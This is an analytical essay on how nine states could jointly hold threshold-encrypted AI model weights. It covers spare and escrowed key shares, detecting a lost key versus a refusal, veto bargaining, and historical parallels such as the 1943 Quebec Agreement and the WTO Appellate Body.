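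Spare shares don't protect an AI lock against obsolete equipment if they are stored on the same kind of device as the originals. If the members' devices can't export their shares, the members must decrypt the weights and encrypt them again under a new key while at least six of the old devices still work. They also need to start early. ICANN took about two and a half years between generating its new root key and using it, mainly to give computers around the world time to add it to their trusted keys.

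### Leaving a spare with an outsider

Domestic backups all fail if the state collapses or an invader seizes its capital. *Escrow*, which means depositing a spare with a third party such as a neutral state or an international organisation, could cover that case. How much any one custodian holds matters most. The table compares several arrangements under the six-of-nine rule, again assuming that every holder independently has a 5 per cent chance of losing what it has and a 5 per cent chance of having it stolen.

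| Arrangement | Chance of lockout | Chance that enough shares are stolen |
|---|---|---|
| No spares | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 870,000 |
| One custodian has copies of all nine shares | 1 in 31,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Nine custodians have one copy each | 1 in 200 million | 1 in 18,000 |
| One custodian has a new tenth share | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 360,000 |
| Each founder splits its share 2 of 3 at home | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 84 billion |

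Giving one custodian copies of all nine shares defeats the purpose of the scheme, because a thief can then rob one office instead of six governments, and the office's staff can open the weights whenever they like. Even if the custodian holds only three copies, a thief who steals them needs to rob only three governments, as long as the custodian doesn't hold copies of those governments' shares.

The tenth share looks much better, since it cuts the chance of lockout by a factor of ten and only slightly more than doubles the chance of theft. It can also stand in for any missing founder. But five founders and the custodian of the tenth share would have six shares between them, enough to decrypt, so the other four founders could no longer block decryption without the custodian's help. The custodian might promise to use the share only when a founder has lost its own, but the four dissenters would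 then depend on the custodian to keep that promise and to tell a lost share from a withheld one.

Abelson and colleagues argued against key escrow in 1997 and again in 2015, in the dispute over whether governments should have a way into other people's encrypted data. Two objections from that dispute also apply to keys that control AI. A store of spare keys is a more valuable target than any one key, as the second row of the table shows. And a procedure for releasing spares gives attackers another way in, since forging a request or bribing a clerk may be easier than breaking into a vault.

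Other parts of the dispute apply less well to a treaty escrow. Governments wanted access to messages against the senders' wishes, and investigators would have needed it often and in secret. A treaty escrow would hold a few keys for owners who want them back, and the members could require every release to be public. The consequences of having no spare also differ. Someone who loses the key to a message can usually ask the sender to send the message again, but nobody can resend the weights of a trained model.

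On these numbers, the members have good reason to start with nested sharing and annual repairs, which make loss less likely without giving an outsider any power. Escrow adds protection only against the ruin of a whole state. If the members want that protection, they can limit the concentration problem by using several custodians and giving each at most one share.

### Who may release a spare

The owner of a share can keep a veto over its release by encrypting the spare before giving it to a custodian and keeping the password somewhere else, perhaps in an embassy abroad. A thief who robs only the custodian can't read the spare. Recovery requires both parties, much as IANA needs both the recovery holders' cards and its own encrypted copies. But if the owner loses the password in the same disaster as the share, the spare is useless.

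If owners had no veto, a spare could still be used after its owner was destroyed, but the owner could no longer be sure of being able to refuse. Suppose five of the nine founders want to open the weights and Japan is among the four that don't. If the five can persuade a custodian to release Japan's spare, they have the sixth share they need. In effect, the threshold has dropped from six founders to five, and those five can override Japan's refusal.

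ICANN's pandemic plan suggests one way to decide who may authorise the release of a spare key. The further an option departed from normal practice, the more senior the approval it needed. The head of IANA could decide to rely on American volunteers, ICANN's president could approve the staff-only ceremony, and only the board could stop signing. Similarly, a treaty could let a state collect its own spare on written request, but require all eight other founders to agree before anyone opened the spare of a state that could not be reached. Agreement would be harder than it was at ICANN, whose president and board belong to one organisation and share an interest in keeping the internet running. Eight governments may disagree about whether the ninth is unreachable or just uncooperative.

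A state might also falsely claim to have lost its share in order to get another. If the other members repair the original share, the state has two copies of the same point on the curve. These count as one share, but the state could keep one copy and pass the other to an ally or an intelligence service. If the members instead issue a share at a new point and leave the old one valid, the state has two of the six shares it needs, and three such claims would give it four.

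The members can remove most of the incentive to report a false loss by refreshing every share whenever anyone reports one. The old share no longer works with the new ones. A member who lied about losing it could use it only with five others who had secretly kept their old shares, and those six could already open the weights with their new shares. IANA's rule that recovery holders get a complete new set, rather than one replacement, has a similar effect.

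A refresh is risky because it leaves any member that doesn't take part with a share that no longer works. Six founders could use one state's reported loss as a pretext for a refresh without the other three. The six would then control the weights, and if any of them later lost its share, nobody could open the file. The treaty should therefore require all nine members to take part in a refresh, as IANA requires all seven of its holders to attend, and set out what happens if a member is absent.

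## Can the others tell a lost key from a refusal or a cut line?

Suppose the founders need six shares and Japan's doesn't arrive. The device that holds it may have burned, an earthquake may have cut Tokyo off, an attacker may be blocking Japan's messages, or the Japanese government may have decided to stay away. The other eight see the same silence in every case, but they should respond differently. They can repair a lost share, and they can wait for a broken connection to come back. A deliberate absence is closer to a vote against. If they treat it as a loss and carry on without Japan, they take away blocking power that the lock was designed to give it.

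### A dead participant and a slow one

Computer scientists met this problem when they tried to make groups of machines agree on a decision. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proved the basic result, that no fixed procedure can guarantee agreement if even one machine may stop without warning. The proof assumes that the network eventually delivers every message but sets no limit on how long a message or a machine may take, so the others can't tell a machine that has stopped from one that is very slow.

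Part of the argument also applies to nine governments voting on whether to open the weights, where a unanimous vote decides the answer. If the votes change from all yes to all no, one government at a time, at some point a single government's vote, say Canada's, flips the result. But Canada might fall silent before telling anyone how it voted. The other eight would then have the same information whichever way Canada had voted, so any decision they reached without it would be the same in both cases. The votes alone therefore can't always settle the outcome, which may depend on whether Canada's message arrives in time. The rest of the proof shows that badly timed delays can keep the group undecided forever.

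Fischer and colleagues pointed out that practical solutions remain possible under more realistic assumptions about timing. The usual solution is a deadline, but missing it is only grounds for suspicion. *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) describes machines that regularly send each other messages to show they are alive. If one misses its deadline, the others list it as a suspect. If it then reports, they take it off the list and allow it more time in future. In the paper's procedures based on this method, a mistaken suspicion may delay a decision but can't produce conflicting decisions.

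Isis, a toolkit for building distributed programs, took the opposite approach and forced a wrongly suspected machine to shut down. *Using Process Groups to Implement Failure Detection in Asynchronous Environments* (Ricciardi and Birman, 1991) describes a similar scheme, in which the group removes members it presumes dead and a machine that recovers has to join as a new member. *On the impossibility of group membership* (1996) proves that, without timing assumptions, a group can't be sure of agreeing on who belongs to it, even if it is allowed to remove live members by mistake.

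Removing the wrong server does little harm, because another can do the same work. A treaty can't treat Japan that way.

### A public challenge

Zhang and colleagues began their work on lost cryptocurrency keys with a paradox. Three partners want a rule that all three must sign, except that two may act if the third disappears. But any two could pretend that the third has disappeared, so in practice the rule requires only two signatures. The exception makes sense only if the two have to prove the disappearance.

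Their proof of disappearance, a *Paralysis Proof*, works as follows:

1. A partner posts a challenge to the missing one on a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together and that no single party can edit.
2. The accused partner has a fixed time to answer by signing with her key. In their Bitcoin version this is 144 blocks of the ledger, or about 24 hours.
3. If she answers, the accusation lapses and the rule stays as it was.
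4. If she doesn't, the unanswered challenge is the proof, and the others can switch to a rule that no longer needs her.

In the Bitcoin version, a program in a secure enclave prepares two transactions. The first creates a coin worth almost nothing, which the accused can spend at once but the enclave can spend only after 144 more blocks. The second moves the partners' whole fund out of her control, and must also spend the tiny coin to be valid. If she spends the coin first, the second transaction becomes invalid. Zhang and colleagues tested both cases, one where the accused responds and one where she stays silent, on Bitcoin's test network.

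The method depends on a channel that the accusers can't block. Otherwise eight founders could challenge Japan, cut its connections for a day and present its silence as proof. Everyone must be able to send and receive messages within a known time limit, and nobody must be able to erase them. The time limit is the timing assumption that Fischer and colleagues left out.

### Which downgrades are safe

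Zhang and colleagues call a member *live* if it can still act, and define two guarantees. *Safety* means that members can use the key only when the current rule allows it, and that the rule changes only when the agreed policy permits a change given which members are actually live. This protects a live member from a false accusation. *Liveness* means that live members who satisfy the rule get access, and permitted rule changes take effect, within a bounded time, so the others do not have to wait forever.

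Neither guarantee determines which changes the policy should permit. Here they add a third condition, *privilege preservation*, under which the live members may never move to a rule that a group could satisfy without including every one of them.

Their example is a committee of four that acts by majority, which means three votes. If one member goes missing, their definition requires the committee to keep the three-vote threshold, so the remaining three must all agree. Lowering the threshold to two, a majority of those three, would let any two act against the third, who would lose her veto although she never went missing.

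They also define *paralysis-freeness*. If the live members can no longer satisfy the current rule, they must be able to switch to one that requires all of them, provided the policy contains such a rule.

### Six of nine

When a founder disappears, the others could recalculate Forethought's two-thirds threshold from the number who remain. Or they could keep the threshold at six while at least six founders remain, and require all of them to agree once there are fewer.

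| Founders still live | Two-thirds, recalculated | Six, or all who remain |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 5 | 6 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |

After three founders have gone, recalculation lets four of the remaining six open the weights over the objections of the other two. Under the original threshold, the six could still have opened the weights together, and any one of them could have prevented it, so recalculation repeats the committee's mistake. Privilege preservation forbids this step and the earlier one to five of seven. The second rule satisfies both conditions because it leaves the threshold unchanged while at least six founders are live, and requires all five when only five are left.

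Recalculation also gives members a reason to get others struck off. If four founders want to open the weights and five object, the four need to remove only three of the objectors. Under the second rule they would have to remove all five, since any objector who is still live can block them.

There is still an argument for recalculation. With all nine founders live, no single founder had a veto. If three disappear, each of the remaining six gains one by accident and could demand concessions for its signature. Privilege preservation protects these vetoes as if the treaty had granted them. The founders may not want that, but admitting new members is a safer remedy than recalculation. Issuing new shares takes six founders, so all six survivors would have to accept the newcomers.

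### Lowering a threshold that is part of the key

A Bitcoin partnership can change its signing rule by moving the money to a new address. The founders can't do the same with a decryption key, because its threshold is built into the shares. Five shares will never be enough, whatever the treaty says, so the founders have to prepare for a lower threshold before they need it.

Zhang and colleagues describe a variant in which three partners create four keys, any three of which can spend the fund, and leave the fourth in an enclave that releases it only on receiving a Paralysis Proof. The founders could leave a tenth share with a custodian, who would release it only after a public challenge had shown that no more than five founders were live. The challenge would give the custodian a better test than its own judgement for telling a lost share from a withheld one.

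But dishonest members can feign death, as Zhang and colleagues' formal model allows, and here it would help them. Say that five founders want to open the weights and four object. Four of the five stop answering. After the challenge expires, only the fifth conspirator and the four objectors appear live, so the custodian releases the tenth share. The fifth conspirator combines it with its own share and the four silent conspirators' shares, which makes six. A Bitcoin downgrade would have cancelled the silent conspirators' keys, but their shares of a decryption key still work.

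To prevent this, the live founders and the custodian must refresh their shares before the release and destroy the old ones. Even if the fifth conspirator secretly kept its old share, the group would have only five old shares that fit together. A refresh without all nine founders is justified in this case because the absent ones have had a public chance to object.

### When the line is cut

Ethereum, a large cryptocurrency network, automatically reduces the voting power of participants who stop voting. Its validators, the participants who vote on new entries in the ledger, have voting power in proportion to the money they have deposited. An entry becomes final only if validators with more than two-thirds of that power vote for it, so nothing can become final if over a third goes silent. *Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget* (2017) proposed an *inactivity leak* for this situation, which slowly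 drains the deposits of silent validators until those still voting have two-thirds of the power.

Ethereum first triggered the leak in May 2023, according to Pavloff, Amoussou-Guenou and Tucci-Piergiovanni (2024), in *Byzantine Attacks Exploiting Penalties in Ethereum PoS*. It begins after four voting rounds of 6.4 minutes each without a final result. A silent validator's inactivity score rises by 4 every round, and in each round it loses a fraction of its deposit equal to its score divided by 2^26, or about 67 million. After t silent rounds, the fraction of the deposit that remains is therefore close to

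e^(−t² / 2^25).

If nine equal founders used this formula and four went silent, the other five would have two-thirds of the power once each silent founder's deposit had fallen to 62.5 per cent of its original size. That takes about 3,970 rounds, or 18 days. The penalties start very small, so a validator that returns after a day has lost almost nothing.

The leak fails badly when the silent validators are still running but cut off by a network failure. Each side sees the other as silent and drains its deposits, until each can finalise its own version of the ledger. The 2017 proposal acknowledged this problem. Pavloff and colleagues show that dishonest validators in contact with both sides can bring about the conflicting ledgers sooner, but consider such attacks unlikely in practice because the disruption would have to last so long.

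A similar break could separate the five founders in the Five Eyes alliance from the other four. Each side would challenge the other on its own copy of the ledger and get no answer. Either downgrade rule in the table would then let each side act without the other. If each side had a copy of the encrypted weights and enough reserve shares, two rival groups would end up running the same model.

The founders can prevent this by never letting the threshold fall below five, since nine members can't form two separate groups of five. With that minimum, a downgrade lets the system survive the loss of four members instead of three. If five are lost, the remaining four stay locked out.

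### A signed refusal

A government that answers a challenge with a signed refusal has proved that it is present and that its key works, so its answer must stop the downgrade even if the others dislike it. Whether the others may override the refusal in an emergency is a separate question, and they shouldn't settle it by pretending that the government is missing.

Once the treaty has this rule, staying silent is a poor way to refuse. A founder that ignores a challenge risks losing its part in the decision, while one that signs a refusal keeps it. The others also learn from a signed refusal who is blocking them, and can ask why.

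Zhang and colleagues originally used "paralysis" more broadly, to include partners who can't agree and a partner who withholds a signature to blackmail the rest. Their paper treats one kind of refusal as paralysis. In this case, a customer and a custodian each hold one of two keys to a fund, and the custodian must sign if the customer gives the right password. If the custodian refuses, the customer posts the encrypted password as a challenge. The custodian's enclave can answer only if the password is wrong, so a custodian that refuses a valid request can't answer and loses its role.

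This works because a machine can check a password, but no program can check whether Germany's doubts about a safety test are reasonable. A treaty could still specify a few duties that are easy to verify, such as signing a routine licence once six named inspectors have approved it, and treat a state that fails to perform one as absent. For everything else, it has to treat a signed refusal as a refusal.

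### Replacing a key without lowering the threshold

A founder may be present and willing but unable to sign because it has lost its key. Striking it off would be a mistake. If it has lost a share of the decryption key, the others can repair the share. A different method is available for a lost signing key of the kind that chips check before starting a job. Blackshear, Chalkias and colleagues, in *Reactive Key-Loss Protection in Blockchains*, designed it for people who have lost the key to a cryptocurrency account and made no backup. They call it KELP, and it has three phases:

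1. The claimant *commits* by posting a scrambled statement that names the account and the address that should take it over, and pays a fee.
2. Within a few hours or days, the claimant *reveals* the statement and pays a second fee, perhaps a tenth of the account's balance.
3. The owner then has months or even years to *challenge* the claim by signing with the old key. If nobody does, the claimant takes over the account.

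An owner who defeats a false claim keeps both fees, which makes guessing expensive. The first phase is secret, so a stranger can't see a genuine claim and rush in with a rival one. Nine governments that know each other would need these defences less, though they would want some penalty for false claims. KELP would appeal to them because it leaves the project with nine founders and a threshold of six, so nobody's blocking power changes. But it can't recover a lost decryption share, which no new key can replace.

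KELP also gives an adversary a reason to destroy a key, because the owner then can't contest the adversary's claim to the account. Blackshear and colleagues suggest a second key, called a *dead man's key*, that can only challenge claims. The owner can copy it widely, since a thief could use it only to obstruct. A founder with such a key could answer a Paralysis Proof challenge even after losing its share, and ask the others to repair the share. The second key wouldn't prove that the share still worked, so the founders would still need the regular dummy-file tests.

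### How long to wait

The response window is a day for the Bitcoin partners and months or years for KELP. Blackshear and colleagues give several reasons for a long window. The owner may be away, and after noticing the claim may have to fetch the key from offline storage or gather several signatories. A long window also makes censorship harder, because an attacker has to keep blocking the owner's answer until the window closes.

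All of these reasons are stronger for governments at war. A government moving its ministries out of a bombed capital may take weeks to reach its key, and its enemies will want the others to remove it during those weeks. A cyberattack could have the same effect without any bombing. But the longer the remaining founders wait, the longer they may be unable to use their own system.

The founders could choose the window based on how much harm a mistake would do. If five founders wrongly approve a licence that expires in a week, the sixth can object when it returns, and the damage is limited to that week's use. If they wrongly open the weights, they can keep a readable copy for good. A few days might be enough for the licence, but six months would be short for the weights. The treaty could also give a founder more time after each time the others wrongly suspected it, an idea borrowed from Chandra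 and Toueg.

Diplomats offer a second way to check. Before a downgrade takes effect, the treaty could require the other founders to ask the silent government's ambassadors in several capitals whether it is still functioning, and to cancel the challenge if any of them confirms that it is. An attacker would then have to silence several embassies in addition to blocking the electronic channel. The ambassadors could also carry copies of the dead man's key, which would let them object on the public record without relying on the host government to pass on the objection.

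Embassies can also give false confirmations. After a coup, two people may both claim to be the ambassador, or a diplomat may go on speaking for a government that no longer controls anything. Counting any confirmation as a sign of life would leave the system locked in such cases. It still makes sense to count doubtful confirmations, because the founders can end a lockout once they have worked out who governs, but they can't take back readable weights.

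### Assumptions that fit rival states badly

The Bitcoin version of Paralysis Proofs relies on SGX, Intel's technology for secure enclaves. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the machine's owner can switch the enclave off or delay its messages, and that researchers have extracted secrets from such enclaves by observing side effects of their calculations. An enclave also has no trustworthy clock, so the Bitcoin version measures time in blocks.

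Business partners might accept those risks, but states have much greater means of attack and more to gain. In the basic version, the enclave's key can spend the whole fund by itself, and each partner runs an enclave with a copy of that key so that the system doesn't depend on one machine. With nine founders, each would have a master key inside a chip on its own premises, where a national laboratory could work on it undisturbed, and one success would open the weights. Intel is also an American company, and the founders want the lock partly as a safeguard against the United States. The version with a reserve share is much safer, because breaking the enclave yields only one of the six shares needed.

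For signing keys, the founders could do without enclaves. Zhang and colleagues' version for Ethereum runs as a *smart contract* (a program on the public ledger), which records challenges and removes members who fail to answer. But anyone can read what a smart contract stores, so it can't hold a secret share of a decryption key. To hold that share, the founders would need either an enclave or human custodians who read the ledger and decide whether a challenge has succeeded. Blackshear and colleagues similarly conclude that recovering a lost key takes either an assumption about timing or a trusted third party.

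Zhang and colleagues assume that every member can always reach the public ledger, but a government can lose its internet access through sabotage or invasion. Radio, satellite links and embassies would help, but none of them guarantees delivery within a day.

Zhang and colleagues' model also assumes that an incapacitated member stays incapacitated, but states can recover. An occupied country may regain its independence, or a government in exile may return with its old share and find that a refresh has made it useless. If the other five founders had received the reserve share in the meantime, they could open the weights without the returning founder, even though six founders would again be live. The treaty should oblige the five to issue the returning founder a new share and to cancel the reserve share through another refresh, though the cryptography cannot force them to do so.

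## When a state refuses its key, is the veto working or being abused?

A signed refusal doesn't show why a government refused. Suppose the rule requires key shares from all nine founders, and Japan withholds its share because testers have found that a new model deceives them. Some founders would have had little reason to join without the power to refuse in such a case. If Japan instead withholds its share to get the United States to drop a tariff on cars, it would probably still cite safety, but the other founders would be held up by a dispute that has nothing to do with the model.

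### What one signature is worth

Suppose a halt costs eight of the nine members $10 million a month each, and the ninth only $2 million, perhaps because it uses the system less. If the rule requires all nine shares, the ninth member can withhold its share until the others pay it. The other eight lose a total of $80 million a month, so they would gain by paying anything less than that to restart. The ninth would gain by accepting any payment, since the halt is costing it $2 million a month.

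Where they settle within that range depends on their patience and nerve. If they split the total saving of 82 evenly, each side ends up 41 better off. The refuser saves 2 by restarting, so the others pay it the remaining 39, or almost 5 each. Its threat is believable because a six-month halt costs it only 12 but costs the others 480.

Several members can try this at once. If one of the other eight also refuses and both demand 39, the remaining seven would have to pay 78, but they lose only 70 a month with the system off. They would rather leave it off than pay, although all nine would be better off with it running.

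When six of nine keys are required, one, two or three refusing states gain nothing, because the others can carry on without paying them. Four refusers can block the rest and again demand payment, but they ask for less because their group now includes members who are themselves losing 10 a month.

| Rule and refusers | Refusers' monthly loss | Others' monthly loss | Payment if they split the saving evenly |
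|---|---|---|---|
| Nine needed, one refuses | 2 | 80 | 39 |
| Six needed, one refuses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Six needed, four refuse (one loses 2, three lose 10) | 32 | 50 | 9 |
| Six needed, four refuse (each loses 2) | 8 | 50 | 21 |

A group that forms only for money is also easy to split. In the third row, the four would get 2.25 each. But the other five need only one more share, so they can offer 3 to one of the four and nothing to the rest. Each of the four therefore has a reason to settle before another does. An alliance might still hold together because its members have other dealings with each other, and so might four governments that all believe the model is dangerous.

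A six-of-nine rule therefore prevents a lone opportunist from blocking a decision, but it lets the other states ignore just as easily a lone government that has noticed a real danger before anyone else.

### Taking the money proves little

Offering payment is not a reliable test of a refuser's sincerity, because a sincere objector may also accept. Suppose, under the nine-share rule, that the refuser expects the running system to cause it 50 a month in harm. Restarting would save it 2, so it needs at least 48 to sign, and the other eight would gain by paying anything up to 80. Splitting the remaining 32 evenly gives the refuser 64. An opportunist would get only 39, so it has good reason to claim that it is frightened.

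If the expected harm is above 82 a month, the eight won't pay enough to satisfy the refuser. The members then lose less in total from the halt than they would from running the system, so the veto has worked. But this calculation includes only harm to the members. If the danger also threatens countries outside the project, the nine can agree on a payment and run the system at those countries' risk, because the payment compensates the refuser without making the model any safer.

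How long a government holds out is slightly better evidence. The opportunistic government loses 2 a month by waiting, while the worried government prefers the halt by 48. But a loss of 2 a month is small, so a long refusal doesn't rule out opportunism.

The members could make waiting more expensive by charging a refuser, say, 20 a month and giving the money to the others. An opportunist would then lose 22 a month and the eight would lose 60, so an even split would give it 19 instead of 39. The worried government would still prefer the halt, but one that genuinely expected harm of 15 a month would now sign to avoid the fee. Rich governments could also afford to object more often than poor ones.

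### Reasons and grounds

A treaty could require a state to give a reason whenever it refuses. A state abusing its veto could usually find one, because the test report on any powerful model is likely to contain something worrying. The requirement is more useful if the state must also name the evidence that would change its mind. If Japan says it will sign once independent testers have repeated an experiment, the other states can arrange that. If Japan then raises one new objection after another, the other states have grounds for suspicion, although tests of a new system sometimes reveal new problems.

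Requiring a state to give a safety reason for refusing goes further, because somebody has to decide whether the reason is good enough. If a panel of experts can reject a refusal, the panel holds the real veto, and governments will fight over who sits on it. A panel that can only publish its opinion leaves the veto with the members but makes a weak excuse embarrassing.

A state can also have good reasons to refuse that are unrelated to safety. Forethought gives the other eight founders key shares partly as protection against the United States. If the US government kept the best models for its own agencies, the eight could reasonably refuse to unlock the next one even if every model were safe. Aarne and Petrie note that some people could welcome using this kind of leverage to press for a fairer division of the benefits or a higher standard of safety. A rule that accepted only safety grounds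 would take that leverage away.

The treaty could instead forbid members from trading signatures for unrelated concessions. That would at least stop a state from openly demanding tariff concessions in return for its signature. But governments can make such trades without writing them down, and a later concession on tariffs might have nothing to do with the key.

### Who signs the rules on the chips

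The same choice arises for the rules that AI chips enforce, which Aarne and Petrie discuss. In their basic design, a rule change takes effect only if all of a small set of *approvers* sign it. The approvers would be major states or blocs, and smaller states could act together as one approver. Each chip's security processor would receive the approvers' public keys during assembly. Each set of rules would expire after a period such as three months, and a chip without a current set would shut down.

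Unanimity makes it hard for any group to write rules for its own political ends. But a new restriction also needs the signature of the approver least worried about the risk, so that approver in effect sets the level of risk for everyone. Adding approvers strengthens the protection against abuse, but it also slows agreement and makes it more likely that one of them has a very high tolerance for risk.

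Unanimity has the opposite effect on the weights. If all nine shares are needed to start a model, the most cautious founder decides whether it runs. Unanimity favors whoever is content with the default, which for the weights is that the model stays locked.

Aarne and Petrie describe a way to give chip rules a cautious starting point too. After a serious accident, states might ban every computing job above a moderate size and then add exceptions for particular kinds of work. An approver that refused to sign an exception would then keep the restriction in place. But the states could never tighten these rules, and better algorithms might eventually make jobs below the original limit dangerous.

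The main alternative to unanimity is a supermajority, in which a rule change needs k of n votes. Aarne and Petrie warn that the majority could turn this system against one state. The majority might slow down a type of chip or model used mainly by that state, because of a political quarrel or to force a leading developer to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie considered limiting what future rules could contain, but found this technically difficult. It is also hard to define "no rule may disadvantage a particular state" precisely enough for a chip to enforce.

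They therefore expect major states to demand enough votes to block a change alone. They put that number at n − k, which is one too few. Under a six-of-nine rule, blocking takes four votes, not three. The veto that Forethought's voting rules give the United States fits their prediction.

A supermajority rule also has an advantage, because the power to overrule one state could prevent it from dominating the rest. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states might accept the arrangement if they were uncertain which of them it would be used against, though the United States would probably be less uncertain than the Netherlands.

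The most troubling refuser in their analysis is an approver that has secretly bypassed the rules on its own chips. If it refuses to sign the next update, everyone else's chips shut down while its own keep running. If this advantage is worth 15 a month to the approver, then like the worried government it prefers the halt to continue and will turn down small payments, so its refusal looks principled. Requiring it to give reasons won't expose the cheating. The others would need inspections, or chips that can prove remotely which rules they are running, and even then the approver might claim to have lost the chips it has hidden.

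### Accepting a veto over research

Aarne and Petrie's basic design would let a fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the current rules, so that one refusal could not shut everything down. But they also present a case for keeping the veto. Because advanced AI could affect the whole world and might threaten human survival, arguably nobody should develop it without the consent of every major stakeholder. On this view, the veto is working as intended when one refusal causes a halt.

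They think the veto would be most feasible if it covered chips used for research and development but not those that run finished systems. The latter could operate under a fixed baseline set of rules that prevents their use for research. A refusal would then delay the next model without switching off the one that hospitals use.

The separation would also make hold-outs less profitable. Suppose that 7 of each member's monthly loss of 10 comes from losing existing services and 3 from delayed research. A state that can block only research can demand at most 24 a month from the other eight, instead of 80.

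However, the figure of 3 could be far too low. If a rival outside the agreement keeps working, or a member is cheating, each month of delay may lose the others a lead that they can't recover. Aarne and Petrie themselves expect major states to find indefinite exclusion from frontier research unacceptable. A state might accept universal consent when it signs the treaty but abandon it the first time another member refuses.

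### Britain's veto on the bomb

In 1943 the United States accepted a British veto over its use of the atomic bomb. The *Quebec Agreement*, which Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed that August, pooled their countries' work on the bomb, and each government promised not to use it against third parties "without each other's consent". The promise was mutual, but wartime production was in America. Britain also agreed to let the American president set the terms on which it would share in any post-war commercial benefits, according to Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*.

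Britain had a protective reason for wanting the clause. *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)* records that in November 1947 Robert Lovett, the under secretary of state, told Senators Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper that the British feared reprisals against their own country if the United States used the bomb in a European war. Britain could have suffered for an American decision, much like the worried government in the bargaining example.

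At the Pentagon on 4 July 1945, Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson gave the British government's consent to using the atomic bomb against Japan, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945). The published extracts mention no condition, only that Churchill might wish to discuss the matter with the president in Berlin. The Americans had the weapons, and no physical lock would have stopped them if Britain had refused.

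After the war the partners quarrelled over information and uranium. Britain wanted technical help with its own atomic programme and felt the Americans were withholding it. Arneson explains that from July 1946 the two countries split new ore equally, so stocks piled up in Britain while the American programme ran short. The consent clause became part of the dispute once members of Congress learned of it and pressed for its removal.

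Lovett told the senators that he wanted to scrap the clause and ship most of Britain's 3,250 tons of uranium to the United States. Vandenberg asked whether the United States could link the ore to Marshall Plan aid, the American money for rebuilding Europe. According to Forrestal, Vandenberg added that he would feel obliged to propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain if Lovett's aims were not met. The side trying to remove the veto was therefore considering unrelated pressure, a tactic people usually fear from the veto holder.

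The talks opened on 10 December. In the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1947), Lovett explains that the Americans had moved them forward to keep the subject out of Congress's debates on European aid. On 7 January 1948 the governments adopted an informal agreement that ended the consent clause.

Two weeks later, Lovett gave the congressional atomic energy committee the terms (*Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, 1948). The United States would receive all of the Belgian Congo's uranium production for two years, and Britain's idle stocks would shrink to a small fraction. Britain would get an information exchange that Lovett considered "heavily loaded in our favor". Arneson later counted nine areas of exchange and acknowledged that the Americans shared less than Britain would have liked.

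These American papers don't show whether the threat to their aid moved the British. Lovett said that the British negotiators had arrived with orders not to ship a single pound of ore, and that frank talk about Western security had changed their minds, but he had reason to present the result to Congress as a friendly bargain. The veto, the ore and the information were all part of one package, so a rule against unrelated concessions would have been difficult to apply.

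Britain didn't lose its veto by misusing it. Britain had consented to the bomb's only wartime use, and Lovett objected that the wartime agreements seemed to place "unwarranted restraints" on American action. In Hansard (1954), the record of parliamentary debates, the British member of parliament Lieutenant-Colonel Bromley-Davenport objected instead to the loss of the veto, complaining that after the 1948 agreement "our finger is no longer on the safety catch".

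The Americans were careful not to restore the veto by accident. In December 1950, during the Korean War, President Truman told Clement Attlee, Churchill's successor, that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Jessup (1950) noted in *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)* that Attlee asked whether to put this in writing. Truman declined, saying that writing a man's word down made it no better. He later corrected the spoken promise too. American officials argued for deleting the promise from the British minutes, and the British removed it from the copy they exchanged but kept it in their own files.

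These events suggest that the strongest member may want to act alone again even if nobody has abused the veto. They don't refute Aarne and Petrie's argument that consent is justified when everyone bears the risk. A cryptographic share would have strengthened Britain's position, because the Americans could not have used the weapons without a code from London. But Britain could have handed over the code in the same negotiations where it lost the clause. In Forethought's design, the United States would have to win over five other governments to reach six shares, which is harder than persuading one.

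The scope of the British clause was also open to argument. Churchill told parliament in April 1954 that if the clause had still been in force, he would have applied it to the hydrogen bomb (Hansard, 1954). The 1943 text dealt with the atomic bomb, and nobody then knew whether a hydrogen bomb would ever exist. A treaty that locks one named AI model would leave it similarly unclear whether its successors were covered, including any that the members trained with the first model's help.

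### Refusing to appoint anyone

Governments can also disable a shared institution by refusing to staff it. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body heard appeals in trade disputes and needed three members for each case. The WTO's member governments appointed them by consensus, so any one government could block a candidate. The United States blocked appointments as members' terms ran out, and in December 2019 the body fell below three members and could no longer hear new appeals.

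The American government blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, arguing that it had exceeded its powers. If so, the United States was using its veto to restrain an institution that had broken the terms its members agreed to. But the block went far beyond that complaint, because it also stopped appeals between countries that had no dispute with the United States. It also let a losing government avoid a binding ruling by appealing to a body that could not hear the case.

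The founders of an AI project can avoid part of this problem by letting each government choose its own key holder. The problem would remain for anyone they had to appoint jointly, such as an inspector whose approval a licence requires or a custodian of a reserve share. The treaty could keep those people in office until the members agreed on successors.

In 2020 some WTO members, including the European Union, set up an interim arrangement that sends appeals between them to arbitrators. They didn't need American consent, because the arrangement binds only the members that join it. Five of the nine founding states in an AI agreement could set up a new inspectorate in the same way if the other four refused to staff the old one. But they could not unlock the weights this way, because five key shares would not be enough.

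## What if a state or its key holder is coerced?

A government may be coerced into signing or refusing a licence. A kidnapper may be holding the official who carries the key, an ally may be threatening tariffs, or soldiers may have taken over the ministry. The public challenge used to detect missing members won't reveal this, because whoever is coercing the government can make it answer on time.

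The founders also have to consider whether a coercer wants the key used or withheld, because a defence against one can make the other easier. If two officials must appear together before a state can sign, a kidnapper has to catch both to force a signature but only one to prevent it.

### Who applies the pressure

Individual custodians are the easiest targets. A spy who wants to copy the model must make six of them use their keys. A saboteur has to stop only four, and each takes less effort because stealing or smashing the device that holds the key is enough.

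A stronger member state can pressure another member's government instead of the person who holds the key. The stronger state wants the key used if the others have refused to open a model it wants to run, and withheld if they are about to open one without its involvement. The pressured government orders its own custodian to comply, so nobody has to break in.

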